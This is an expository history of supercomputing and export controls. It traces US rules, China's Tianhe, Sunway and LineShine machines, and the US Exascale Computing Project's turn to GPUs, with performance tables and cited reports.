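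The Cray XT3, a parallel machine, used processors with a peak of 0.0052 teraFLOP/s each. With 4,096 of them, its APP was 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4,096, or 6.39 WT. The table compares it with two other examples based on the Bureau's guide.

| Computer | Processors | Peak (teraFLOP/s) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cray X1E, a vector machine | 1,024 | 18.5 | 16.6 |
| Cray XT3 | 4,096 | 21.3 | 6.39 |
| Cluster of four-processor servers on Ethernet | 4,096 | 21.3 | 0.00624 |

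The XT3 and the cluster had equally fast processors, but the XT3's rating was 1,024 times higher. As under the old rules, exporters did not add up computers connected by a standard network, so the cluster had the same rating as a single server. The Bureau counted InfiniBand and Myrinet as standard networks, although both were much faster than ordinary Ethernet and supercomputer builders used them widely. An XT3 needed 481 processors to exceed the new measure's main limit of 0.75 WT, but a cluster of those servers stayed under it at any size.

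The change made the rules more consistent, but the government also stopped trying to control clusters, which foreign laboratories could assemble from parts that anyone could buy. It kept control of only a small number of special machines. The formula also gave a rating of zero to any computer that could not do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast it was with shorter numbers. Washington later put more weight on who was buying, through the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. In October 2022 it issued new rules on advanced chips and supercomputers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised.

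## China's supercomputers from Tianhe to LineShine

By 2010 American export rules placed almost no controls on ordinary processors, and China used these chips to build the world's fastest computer. The machine, Tianhe-1A, took first place on the TOP500 that November with 2.57 petaFLOP/s on HPL, the list's standard test. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university in Changsha, built it for a new national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Nearly all its speed came from 14,336 Intel processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs. NUDT designed the network connecting them, which was about twice as fast as the usual commercial network.

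### State plans and local money

Tianhe-1A cost about 600 million yuan ($88 million). Part of the money came from the 863 Program, a national plan for advanced technology named for its founding date, March 1986. Four senior scientists had proposed the plan to Deng Xiaoping after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the 863 Program and set speed targets for supercomputers in successive five-year plans, from one petaFLOP/s by 2010 to about 100 by 2015.

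The ministry paid for only part of each machine, and provinces and cities paid the rest because a national centre could attract companies and researchers. The American weapons laboratories mostly bought computers from private manufacturers, whereas the Chinese ministry paid state institutes to design them. It also kept several teams competing with each other. In 2016 the National Key R&D Program replaced the 863 Program and financed three exascale prototypes, from NUDT, from the state institute behind the Sunway computers, and from Sugon, a company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

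### Tianhe-2 and the Entity List

NUDT's next machine, Tianhe-2, ranked first from June 2013 to November 2015. It was installed in Guangzhou and cost about 2.4 billion yuan ($390 million), which the 863 Program shared with the city and Guangdong province. Each of its 16,000 nodes had two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phis, Intel accelerators with 57 simple cores each. The machine reached 33.9 petaFLOP/s. NUDT planned to add more Intel chips in 2015, which would have roughly doubled its theoretical peak to about 100 petaFLOP/s.

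In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship those chips. Intel applied, and the department refused. On 18 February 2015 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List. BIS said it did so because NUDT had used American parts to build the two Tianhe machines, which BIS believed were used in "nuclear explosive activities". It published no evidence for this, although a military university was an obvious suspect.

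A listing requires exporters to apply for a licence, and BIS announced that it would normally refuse licences for exports to these four organisations. The requirement covered American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods with a large enough share of controlled American content. It mostly did not cover chips that a listed organisation designed itself and had made in Taiwan.

NUDT replaced the Xeon Phis with its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, appeared on the TOP500 list in June 2018, up to three years late. Its peak of 100.7 petaFLOP/s was almost exactly what had been planned. The refusal may not explain the whole delay. Intel did not release its next generation of Xeon Phi until 2016, so an upgrade that relied on it would also have been late. NUDT must also have started work on the Matrix-2000 before the listing, because it presented the chip only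 five months afterward, in July 2015.

### Sunway TaihuLight

In June 2016, sixteen months after the listing, China took first place with Sunway TaihuLight, a machine with no American processors. Installed at the national centre in Wuxi, it reached 93 petaFLOP/s, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology built it, and the central government, Jiangsu province and Wuxi shared the cost of about 1.8 billion yuan ($270 million).

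Each of Sunway TaihuLight's 40,960 nodes had one SW26010 processor with 260 cores. Four cores managed the work and 256 did most of the arithmetic. Each of the 256 had 64 kilobytes of local memory, and programmers had to move data in and out of it themselves. These cores had no ordinary data cache, the fast memory that a processor fills automatically. Leaving out the cache saved circuitry and power but made programs hard to write.

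TaihuLight's main memory was small and slow for such a fast machine. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists its result on HPCG, a test that depends on memory, as only 0.371 petaFLOP/s, or 0.3 percent of its peak. The machine was still useful for science. In 2016 a team that had simulated the atmosphere on it became the first from China to win the Gordon Bell Prize, the annual award for scientific computing that grew out of Bell's $1,000 prizes of the 1980s. A simulation of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake won the following year.

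| Machine | Entered the list | Host city | Main processors | Cost (yuan) | Rmax (petaFLOP/s) | Share of Rpeak | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | Tianjin | Intel Xeon, Nvidia GPUs | 0.6 billion | 2.57 | 55% | 4.0 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Guangzhou | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | 2.4 billion | 33.9 | 62% | 17.8 |
| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | Wuxi | SW26010 | 1.8 billion | 93.0 | 74% | 15.4 |
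| Tianhe-2A (upgrade) | June 2018 | Guangzhou | Intel Xeon, Matrix-2000 | unknown | 61.4 | 61% | 18.5 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | Shenzhen | LX2 | unknown | 2,198 | 80% | 42.2 |

### The listings of 2019 and 2021

Sugon had chosen a different route and planned to build its exascale machine with chips based on an American design. In 2016 the chip maker AMD licensed its new processor design to a joint venture with Hygon, a company linked to Sugon. Hygon could adapt the design and sell the chips in China.

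In June 2019 the US Bureau of Industry and Security added Sugon, Hygon, two related companies and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to its Entity List. It cited the Chinese army's ownership of the institute and Sugon's own statements about military customers. AMD stopped giving Hygon new chip designs, though Hygon kept those it already had. Sugon's exascale machine, meant for the national centre in Shenzhen, fell behind. By the end of 2021 it was the only one of China's three planned exascale machines that had not appeared in some form.

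Hygon survived, and in November 2026 a China Telecom system with Hygon processors and accelerators from MetaX, another Chinese company, entered the TOP500. Hygon chips had last entered the list in November 2018, according to ServerNews.

BIS added seven more organisations to the Entity List in April 2021: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, two designers of Sunway chips, and Phytium, which designed processors for the Tianhe series. The Commerce Department said that they built supercomputers for the Chinese military and for weapons of mass destruction programmes. The *Washington Post* had just reported that a military centre used Phytium chips, made by TSMC of Taiwan, to simulate hypersonic missiles. TSMC reportedly stopped taking Phytium's orders, although it was doubtful that the listing covered chips made in Taiwan.

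### The supercomputer rule of 2022

Until October 2022, the US government had restricted named organisations, and a centre that was not on the list could still buy American parts. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security added a rule for any supercomputer in China, whoever owned it. The rule defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOP/s at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres), enough for 400 racks measuring 4 by 4 by 6.5 feet.

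The volume limit separates a supercomputer from a company's scattered servers, which might add up to the same speed but could not work closely on one problem. It also avoids a weakness of the 2006 formula, which gave a cluster on a standard network the same rating as a single server. The new definition adds up the computing power of everything inside the volume, whatever network connects it. About 1,500 of Nvidia's H200 chips would reach the 64-bit threshold, so the rule also covers AI clusters of moderate size.

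An exporter that knew its chips, computers or components would go into such a machine now needed a licence, even for ordinary commercial parts. The rule also covered foreign products made with American technology, which mattered more than the speed limit because nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software. BIS similarly extended its controls on 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including NUDT and the national centres. This closed the gap that had let TSMC make chips for them. The same package restricted advanced AI chips and the machinery for making advanced chips in China. BIS argued that China used advanced computing to design weapons, speed up military decisions and conduct mass surveillance.

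LineShine, which began operating four years later, falls well within the definition. Its theoretical peak is 27 times the threshold, and its cabinets would fit in the space unless they are taller than 3.5 metres.

### Exascale without a ranking

Chinese laboratories had meanwhile stopped reporting their largest machines, though sources disagree on when. Jon Peddie Research (2026), a consultancy, dates China's last HPL submission to 2019, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts it in 2023. The dates probably differ because the sources count different owners. The national centres stopped submitting results first, while Chinese companies continued to enter ordinary clusters.

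The centres had good reason not to submit their machines to the TOP500 list. American officials had noticed Tianhe-2 when it took first place, and an entry describes a machine's processors, which could draw attention to a foreign supplier. But scientists still wanted credit for their work, and the Gordon Bell Prize requires entrants to report how large a machine they used and how fast their program ran.

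The paper that won the 2021 Gordon Bell Prize simulated a quantum computer on a new Sunway machine. Google had claimed in 2019 that its quantum processor took 200 seconds to do a calculation that would take a conventional supercomputer 10,000 years. The Chinese team did the equivalent in 304 seconds, at 4.4 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. The simulation used about 41.9 million cores, or 107,520 processors with 390 cores each. At an estimated 14 teraFLOP/s per processor, the machine's theoretical peak was about 1.5 exaFLOP/s in double precision. Outsiders could therefore work out, without an official announcement, that China had an exascale machine.

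*A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026) estimates that this machine, OceanLight, reached 1.22 exaFLOP/s on HPL and was running by March 2021. NUDT's Tianhe-3 followed that October, reaching about 1.3 exaFLOP/s, and a later version reached perhaps 1.57. The first American exascale machine, Frontier, entered service in May 2022. If Morgan is right, China had two exascale machines before Frontier, the first by more than a year. The dates and HPL speeds rest on leaks and rumours, but the scientific papers are strong evidence of OceanLight's size.

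LineShine became known in much the same way. In January 2026 *Matrix-PIC* (2026) described a plasma simulation on an "LS pilot system" whose LX2 processors had more than 256 cores. The Shenzhen centre unveiled the full machine in April. The same month, *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) gave results from two Chinese exascale systems, LineShine, which then had 20,480 nodes, and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer, which has 5,632. The second system does not appear under that name among the ten fastest on the TOP500. China has entered LineShine in the ranking but kept its other large systems out, and TOP500 (2026) confirms that none of them had joined by November.

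### The LX2 processor

LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, had helped design Tianhe-2 at NUDT and later ran the Guangzhou centre. Hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra, who visited the machine before it entered the list. PC Gamer reported a plan for a first phase of 100 servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors, followed by 47,000 new processors in 92 cabinets. The figure of 47,000 fits the finished design, in which each cabinet holds 256 nodes with two processors each. The HPL run used 22,680 nodes, or 45,360 processors.

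The LX2 does the heavy arithmetic inside the main processor, while most exascale machines use GPUs or similar accelerators for it. It has 304 cores on two pieces of silicon, and every core contains a vector unit and a matrix unit. The cores use the instruction set of Arm, a British company whose processor designs are used in most smartphones.

Most of the speed comes from the matrix unit. A vector instruction multiplies eight pairs of 64-bit numbers. The matrix unit also takes two rows of eight numbers, but it multiplies every number in one row by every number in the other and adds each of the 64 products to its own running total. Those 64 multiplications and 64 additions are the 128 operations per cycle used to calculate the machine's Rpeak, and they give each processor a peak of 60.3 teraFLOP/s. The matrix units have about four times the peak speed of the vector units, according to *High-Order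 Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026).

This design suits HPL, which consists almost entirely of multiplying matrices. Other programs benefit only if their calculations can be rewritten as products of small matrices. The Shenzhen centre supplies software that does some of this rewriting automatically. Dongarra reports that it speeds up mesh calculations by up to 4.1 times over code the compiler had converted to vector instructions.

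Chinese state media overstate how new LineShine's design is. Xinhua's *Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026) calls it "pioneering", but Japan's Fugaku, six years older, also combined Arm cores with fast memory in one package and had no GPUs. LineShine's main addition is its matrix units.

### Two levels of memory

Each LX2 has 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and 256 gigabytes of ordinary DDR memory. The HBM consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, and it is many times faster than the DDR memory outside the package. Programmers can let the hardware use the HBM as a cache or choose what to keep there. A separate copying engine moves data between the two memories while the cores keep calculating.

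In *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly speed depends on where the data are stored. The 304 cores form eight clusters of 38, each with its own 4 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory.

| Location of the data | HBM (gigabytes per second) | DDR (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest memory | 450 | 125 |
| Elsewhere on the same die | 230 | about the same |
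| On the other die of the processor | 170 | 110 |
| At the node's other processor | 45 | 45 |

A program that reads data from the wrong HBM can lose nine-tenths of its memory speed. The gap between HBM and DDR is also larger than it appears in the first row, because all four clusters on a die share the same DDR connection. When all the clusters read at once, the processor gets about 3,600 gigabytes a second from HBM and 250 from DDR.

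HPL runs well with this arrangement. LineShine's run solved a system of 37.6 million equations, whose matrix took up about 11.3 petabytes. The machine's HBM holds only about 1.5 petabytes, so most of the matrix had to stay in DDR. HPL uses each number millions of times, which leaves plenty of time to copy the next block while the cores work on the current one. The run took about four and a half hours and used about 190 megawatt-hours of electricity.

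Programs that use each number only once or twice run much more slowly because, even from HBM, the processor can read only about 0.07 bytes for every operation it could perform at peak. The Earth Simulator could read 4 bytes per operation. LineShine's 22 petaFLOP/s on HPCG is the best result in the world but only 0.8 percent of its peak. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL and 59 times as fast on HPCG, so its designers made the largest improvement where TaihuLight was weakest.

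### Network and power

LineShine's network, LingQi, connects directly to the processors because the network cards are inside the LX2 package. Each node can send 1.6 terabits a second. In tests for *CerebroSim* (2026), a brain simulation, two nodes exchanged up to 381 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, 95 percent of the theoretical maximum. A message across a single switch took 1.07 microseconds.

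The switches form a four-layer tree, like the CM-5's but far larger. To save money, the designers used optical cables in only one layer and gave the top of the tree less capacity than the bottom. If every node in one half of the machine sent data to the other half at full speed, the traffic would reach about 18 petabits a second, but the guaranteed capacity is only 3.5. This has little effect on programs that mostly exchange data between nearby nodes, but it slows those in which every node must exchange data with every other.

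Morgan thinks LingQi is probably a variant of InfiniBand, though possibly of Ethernet. Ethernet is more likely, because the particle physics simulations in *Performance Portable SU(N) Lattice Gauge Theory Simulation with Kokkos* (2026) sent messages using a protocol designed to run over Ethernet.

LineShine draws about 42 megawatts. Each LX2 processor uses 690 watts at full speed, so the processors account for about three-quarters of the total. At 52 gigaFLOP/s per watt, LineShine is nearly nine times as efficient as TaihuLight and only 15 percent less efficient than El Capitan, the American weapons computer it displaced. A machine made with obsolete chip technology would probably be much less efficient.

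### Lower speed at low precision

The LX2 can process twice as many numbers when they are half as long, so it is four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, with a 16-bit peak of about 240 teraFLOP/s. GPUs designed for AI gain far more speed from shorter numbers. TOP500 ranks LineShine only fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision test, at 7.92 exaFLOP/s. Its gain over HPL was close to the factor of four that the hardware allows, which shows that the chip limited the result, not the software.

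Training a real model went worse. Zhang and colleagues used 40,960 processors to train a 6.3-billion-parameter model that compresses satellite images, averaging 1.54 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or 15.7 percent of the theoretical peak. One reason was limited memory. Training typically needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 100 gigabytes for this model before counting any intermediate results, but a cluster of cores has only 4 gigabytes of HBM, so the team had to spread the data across many clusters and keep most of it in DDR. Software also slowed training, because the standard AI tools are designed for GPUs, and on ordinary processors their small delays between calculations add up.

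The paper compares this result with earlier ones. In the most efficient of those, the Chinese company ByteDance trained a language model on 12,288 Nvidia A100s, a 2020 chip that China could import until 2022. That cluster sustained 2.17 exaFLOP/s, 40 percent more than LineShine, with less than a third as many processors. The comparison is rough because the two machines trained different models. LineShine reached a far higher share of its peak speed than an earlier attempt on Fugaku's type of processor, which reached about 2 percent, and roughly matched the 16 percent of a climate model on 65,536 AMD accelerators.

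The machine is better suited to research that combines simulation with AI. Scientists entered 14 projects run on it for the 2026 Gordon Bell awards, and six became finalists, three of them for the separate climate prize. One simulates the whole planet's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a 1-kilometre grid, at about one simulated year per day. AI models replace some of the physics calculations, reducing the computing by 62 percent. CerebroSim simulated 86 billion neurons with 100 trillion connections. It ran at 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak speed of the nodes it used, which is normal for a program that spends its time fetching scattered data.

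### Who made the chips

Nobody has disclosed who manufactured the LX2, and Dongarra, who visited the machine and received much other detail, states that the production process is also unknown. Morgan writes that the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Users rely on Huawei's BiSheng compiler and mathematical library, which supports this account.

The most likely manufacturer of LineShine's chips is SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. Morgan links China's earlier exascale machines to SMIC and its older production processes, and writes that LineShine took the same approach. American rules also bar foreign foundries from such work. SMIC is still a guess, though, because an intermediary could have obtained the chips abroad.

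LineShine contains about 360,000 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and their source is unknown. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume as late as November 2026. Huawei has not said where the HBM in its own products comes from. LineShine's builders could have bought foreign stacks before the United States restricted their sale to China in December 2024, or the stacks could have come from an unannounced Chinese factory. Xinhua describes LineShine as "fully domestic," but its instruction set is British, and whether its memory is Chinese remains unproven.

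The design has also led to calls for tighter rules. World Trade Scanner's *China’s LineShine Supercomputer Overtakes U.S. Rival, Signalling New Phase in Technology Race* reports that Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California called the lack of strong controls on ordinary processors "a loophole". The loophole hardly exists for this machine, because the Shenzhen centre has been on the Entity List since 2021 and the 2022 rule covers ordinary processors for any Chinese supercomputer.

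The LX2 probably exceeds the limit for AI chips too. Since 2023, BIS has rated a chip by multiplying its speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes, and it restricts data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, even if they are called CPUs. The LX2 performs 960 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 7,680. If SMIC made the chip, Washington could have prevented this only by keeping better equipment out of SMIC's factories.

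BIS (2026) presents the latest American rule, from November 2026, as a way to stop Chinese companies from using restricted AI chips remotely through data centres in other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule also gives foreign foundries fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer is not an advanced one.

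### Why China came back

LineShine's designers told Dongarra that they had built the machine without government funding and therefore considered themselves free to submit it to the TOP500. If that is true, LineShine breaks with thirty years of state plans. But it may be true only in the narrow sense that the money came from public bodies outside the national research programmes. The builder of record, Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, is a company, but the machine stands in a national centre that the city and the science ministry founded. Dongarra's report gives neither a price nor the name of an investor.

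Outside observers suspect a political motive. Addison Snell, an analyst of the supercomputer market, told Reuters that he was surprised by the wish for recognition but not by the speed. Goodrich thinks China wants to persuade other countries that export controls are useless. Secrecy was also less useful by then, because the Shenzhen centre was already on the Entity List and, if all its suppliers were Chinese, it had no foreign suppliers to lose through publicity.

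### Delay or stimulus

Xinhua argues that the controls backfired and became "a catalyst for innovation". Dongarra partly agrees. He told reporters that the limits on GPUs and chip-making machinery had led China to invest in its own technology. There is also evidence that the controls held China back, and which view is better supported depends on the period.

Work on TaihuLight must have begun before the 2015 listing, since designing a 260-core processor, manufacturing 40,960 of them and assembling the computer takes longer than sixteen months. Sunway's designers had been making processors for years, and in 2011 they had installed a machine in Jinan with 8,704 of them and a peak of about one petaFLOP/s. Intel lost a large customer when it was refused an export license, and Tianhe-2A was delayed, but China did not fall in the ranking because it was already funding a second team that did not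 need Intel.

There is a better case that the 2019 listing first delayed a supercomputer in Shenzhen and then gave its owners a strong reason to develop another. Sugon's machine for the Shenzhen centre depended on an American design, and no substitute was ready. The centre had expected an exascale computer in the early 2020s and got one in 2026, though other causes, such as the pandemic, may explain part of the delay. It started on the LX2 in 2023, when it could no longer buy Hygon's successor chips based on AMD's designs, GPUs from Nvidia or manufacturing from TSMC.

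China might have developed such a chip even without the export controls. Its plans had favoured Chinese processors since before 2015, and Japan developed the processor for Fugaku without being under sanctions. The controls probably affected the pace of development and the number of customers more than China's decision to build its own processors. A Chinese laboratory that could buy the best Nvidia chips would have had little reason to wait for an untried processor from Shenzhen.

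BIS said in 2015 that the controls were meant to keep American technology out of nuclear weapons work. They succeeded in that literal sense, since later Chinese flagships used few or no American processors. But China still obtained the computing power, with two exascale machines by the end of 2021. Those machines and LineShine are fast at double-precision arithmetic, which weapons simulations need.

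The controls have had more effect on AI. LineShine's 45,360 processors have a combined 16-bit peak of about 10.9 exaFLOP/s, which about 4,800 Nvidia B200 chips could match. Morgan points out that China will accept high costs and large, hot machines to design aircraft and weapons. A company training AI models has to compete on cost with rivals who can buy the B200.

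## The Exascale Computing Project and the turn to GPUs

LineShine does its arithmetic on ordinary processors, but the American exascale machines get nearly all their speed from GPUs. The main reason is electricity. In 2007 DARPA asked the computer architect Peter Kogge to lead a study of what engineers would need to build an exascale machine by 2015. The study came out in September 2008. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reports that the study found current technology trends "insufficient" to reach exascale within five to ten years.

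### The 20-megawatt limit

The largest computers of the time drew 4 to 6 megawatts, according to *The Tops in Flops* (Kogge, 2011). IBM's design for Blue Waters needed 15 megawatts to reach 10 petaFLOP/s, so an exascale version would have used 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors produce. DARPA wanted a machine that ran on 20 megawatts.

Twenty megawatts divided by 10^18 operations a second leaves 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for each operation. Arithmetic circuits then used about 70, and Kogge expected that to fall to between 5 and 10 within a decade. Moving the data was much harder, because each operation moves almost 200 bits to or from memory, often more than once. With a conventional design, the panel expected each operation to use a total of 1,000 to 10,000 picojoules in 2015.

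The panel therefore sketched a new design, mostly the work of Bill Dally, who later became Nvidia's chief scientist. Each chip had 742 simple cores running at a modest 1.5 gigahertz, with memory chips attached directly to it. The full machine would still have used 67 megawatts, and a later study estimated closer to 500 megawatts. Kogge concluded that exascale might not be possible in the foreseeable future.

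Kogge was too pessimistic. Frontier reached exascale in 2022, and its current HPL result works out at about 18 picojoules per operation, so engineers met DARPA's energy target seven years late. Kogge also warned that programs, which then typically used 5 to 10 percent of a machine's peak speed, would use a smaller share as the number of cores grew. That warning has held up better. On HPCG, the test that depends on memory, Frontier reaches 0.7 percent of its peak speed.

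### Why processors stopped getting faster

The power a circuit uses rises in proportion to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so manufacturers could raise the clock speed without making chips much hotter. By about 2005 the voltage was close to one volt and could not fall much further without making circuits leak current and become unreliable. Most processors have stayed near 3 gigahertz since then.

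Manufacturers could still save power by using more cores at lower speeds. If a core can run at half speed on three-quarters of the voltage, it uses 0.5 × 0.75², or 28 percent, of the power. Two of these cores do the work of one full-speed core with 56 percent of the power, provided the program can divide the work between them.

GPUs take this much further. An ordinary processor devotes much of its circuitry to finishing one sequence of instructions quickly, for example by guessing which way a program will branch. A GPU applies each instruction to a whole row of numbers, as a vector processor does, and switches to other work while it waits for memory. Argonne's Aurora contains both kinds of chip. In *Aurora*, Allen, Anchell and colleagues (2025) report 29.2 teraFLOP/s in double precision from a GPU that draws about 500 watts, and 2.9 from a processor that draws about 350. The GPU therefore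 does about seven times as much arithmetic per watt.

GPUs are harder to program because they usually have their own memory, separate from the main processor's. Each of Aurora's GPUs can read its own memory at 2.1 terabytes a second, but its link to the main processor carries only 64 gigabytes a second. The link can therefore deliver 8 billion numbers a second to a chip that can do 29 trillion operations in that time, so a program that sends its data back and forth at every step leaves the GPU idle most of the time. Programmers have to copy the data across once and then run nearly all of the calculation on the GPU, including parts that are poorly suited to it.

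Even HPL needed a new approach. Early versions for accelerators kept most of the matrix in main memory and sent it to the accelerators in pieces. *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures* (Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues, 2023) explains that this stopped working well because accelerators improved faster than the links to them. The paper's version for Frontier, whose GPUs supply over 98 percent of the peak speed, keeps the whole matrix in GPU memory.

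A GPU also needs enough work to keep its processing units busy. In *Accelerating phase-field simulations on exascale computing systems*, DeWitt, Gardner and colleagues (2026) simulated how particles grow inside a nickel alloy during heat treatment. On one Frontier node, the GPUs were 7.6 times as fast as the ordinary processor on a small version of the simulation and 17.5 times as fast on a version with eight times as many grid points. Both gains are well short of the fiftyfold difference in peak speed between the GPUs and the processor.

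### Roadrunner, Titan and Summit

In 2008, Roadrunner, which IBM built for Los Alamos, became the first machine to reach a petaFLOP/s on HPL. It paired AMD processors with accelerators based on the Cell chip in Sony's PlayStation 3. Programmers had to write separate code for three kinds of core and manage the data passing between them. IBM soon stopped developing the Cell, so much of this code was of little use on later machines. Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in 2013.

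Oak Ridge made a safer choice for Titan in 2012 by using Nvidia GPUs, which had a large market in computer games and could be programmed with CUDA, a system Nvidia had offered since 2006. Titan was ten times as fast as Jaguar, the machine it replaced, and used only slightly more power. Summit followed at Oak Ridge in 2018, with six GPUs in each node compared with Titan's one.

| Machine | Year | Accelerators | Rmax (petaFLOP/s) | Power (megawatts) | Energy per operation (picojoules) |
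|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | 2008 | IBM Cell | 1.03 | 2.3 | 2,300 |
| Titan | 2012 | Nvidia K20X | 17.6 | 8.2 | 470 |
| Summit | 2018 | Nvidia V100 | 149 | 10.1 | 68 |
| Frontier | 2022 | AMD MI250X | 1,353 | 24.6 | 18 |

Almost all of Frontier's extra speed over Titan came from within the node. Titan had 18,688 nodes with a peak of 1.4 teraFLOP/s each, while Frontier has 9,408 with a peak of 191 teraFLOP/s each (Exascale Computing Project, 2022). A program that ran well across thousands of nodes therefore still needed extensive changes to make use of Frontier.

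By June 2026, 277 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 used accelerators, up from 255 six months earlier, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

### What the project paid for

In July 2015 President Obama ordered federal agencies to work towards an exascale computer, and in 2016 the Energy Department began the Exascale Computing Project. The project ended in 2024 and cost about $1.8 billion, excluding the machines, which the laboratories ordered under separate contracts. The government thus spent about as much preparing for the three exascale systems as on the systems themselves. The Exascale Computing Project says it funded 2,800 people.

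Part of the money went to chip and computer makers through a programme called PathForward. *Exascale Computing Project* (Kothe, 2025), a review by the project's former director, puts the government's share at over $280 million for AMD, Cray, HPE, IBM, Intel and Nvidia. The companies covered 40 to 50 percent of the cost. PathForward was meant to influence products that companies also planned to sell elsewhere.

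The six companies met all 267 of their milestones, but this is weak evidence of success because they had agreed to the milestones in advance. The machines are better evidence, since all three use Cray's Slingshot network and two use AMD node designs that the department had helped to fund through PathForward and earlier programmes. The companies might have developed some of this technology anyway, but probably later or with less attention to scientific users.

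The project also paid for about 70 pieces of shared software, such as mathematical libraries and tools for storing data. Its staff tested them together and released them as a collection, E4S, which other agencies now use too. E4S contains more than 120 packages, according to the project's final update, *DOE Exascale Computing Project* (Diachin, 2024).

The third part of the project was rewriting scientific programs. *Experiences Readying Applications for Exascale* (Bauman, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that few if any were ready for an exascale machine in May 2019, when Oak Ridge announced the contract for Frontier. Most GPU programs used CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips, and Frontier would have AMD's. AMD offered a similar system, HIP, and a tool that converted most CUDA code to it automatically. Converted test programs ran at 99.8 percent of their original speed on Summit,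 which used Nvidia chips. On those chips HIP is translated back into CUDA, so the test showed that a laboratory could maintain one version of a program, but not that it would run well on AMD's chips.

Aurora added a third make of GPU, from Intel. Many teams turned to Kokkos and RAJA, two software layers from the weapons laboratories. With these, a programmer writes each loop once, and the layer produces a version for each make of chip. This greatly reduced the risk that code written for one kind of chip would become useless, as much of the work on Roadrunner had.

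### Speedups and targets

Eleven of the project's 24 applications had to run at least 50 times as fast as in 2016. Each team defined a "figure of merit", a rate of useful work, and compared its value on the new machine with its value on an older one. For WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, the rate was how many particles and mesh cells the program could update per second, as *From Compact Plasma Particle Sources to Advanced Accelerators with Modeling at Exascale* (2023) explains. The factor of 50 was roughly the ratio of an exascale machine's speed to that of the department's best machines of 2016, which had peak speeds of around 20 petaFLOP/s.

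Diachin reports that nine of the eleven passed the target, with speedups from 70 to 3,467 and a median of 334. Kothe later counted ten. The project formally required only six to succeed. The table gives some of the results, mainly from the Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Application Development Summaries* (2024) and from Allen and colleagues.

| Application | Subject | Speedup over the baseline |
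|---|---|---|
| WarpX | particle accelerators | about 500 |
| CANDLE | machine learning for cancer research | almost 500 |
| E3SM-MMF | climate and clouds | about 450 |
| EXAALT | materials, atom by atom | nearly 400; 89 on Aurora |
| ExaSky | formation of the universe | about 230 in an early run on Frontier; 277 on Aurora |
| ExaSMR | nuclear reactors | 84 on Aurora |

These impressive speedups depend heavily on the choice of baseline. Kothe, Diachin and Hart (2022) compared WarpX on Frontier with a run on Edison, which had a peak of about 2.6 petaFLOP/s. Frontier's peak is nearly 800 times higher, so a speedup of 500 is less than one might expect from the hardware alone. ExaSky's baseline came from Theta, another machine without GPUs. Its speedup over Summit was only 4.2.

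Bauman and colleagues report that eight applications ran 4.2 to 7.5 times as fast on Frontier as on Summit, although some of these figures compare single GPUs and others compare larger parts of each machine. They chose programs that had improved significantly, so a typical program probably gained less. Frontier was therefore a useful improvement for scientists who already used Summit and a very large one for those who moved from a machine without GPUs.

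Better methods also contributed. The climate program used to simulate 0.011 years, or about four days, per day of computing. The new version simulates five years per day because it models clouds on a 1-kilometre grid inside 25-kilometre cells instead of using the fine grid everywhere. DeWitt and colleagues estimate that the nickel alloy simulation ran 217 to 501 times faster than it would on eight Frontier nodes without GPUs. They attribute a factor of 7.6 to 17.5 to the GPUs, 11 to running on 128 nodes instead of eight, and 2.6 to a better way of stepping through time.

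### Comparing the three machines

The Energy Department ordered its exascale machines from two groups of suppliers. Cray, now part of HPE, built Frontier and El Capitan with AMD chips. Intel was the main contractor for Aurora, and Cray built the cabinets and network.

| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Livermore |
| Approximate price | $600 million | $500 million | $600 million |
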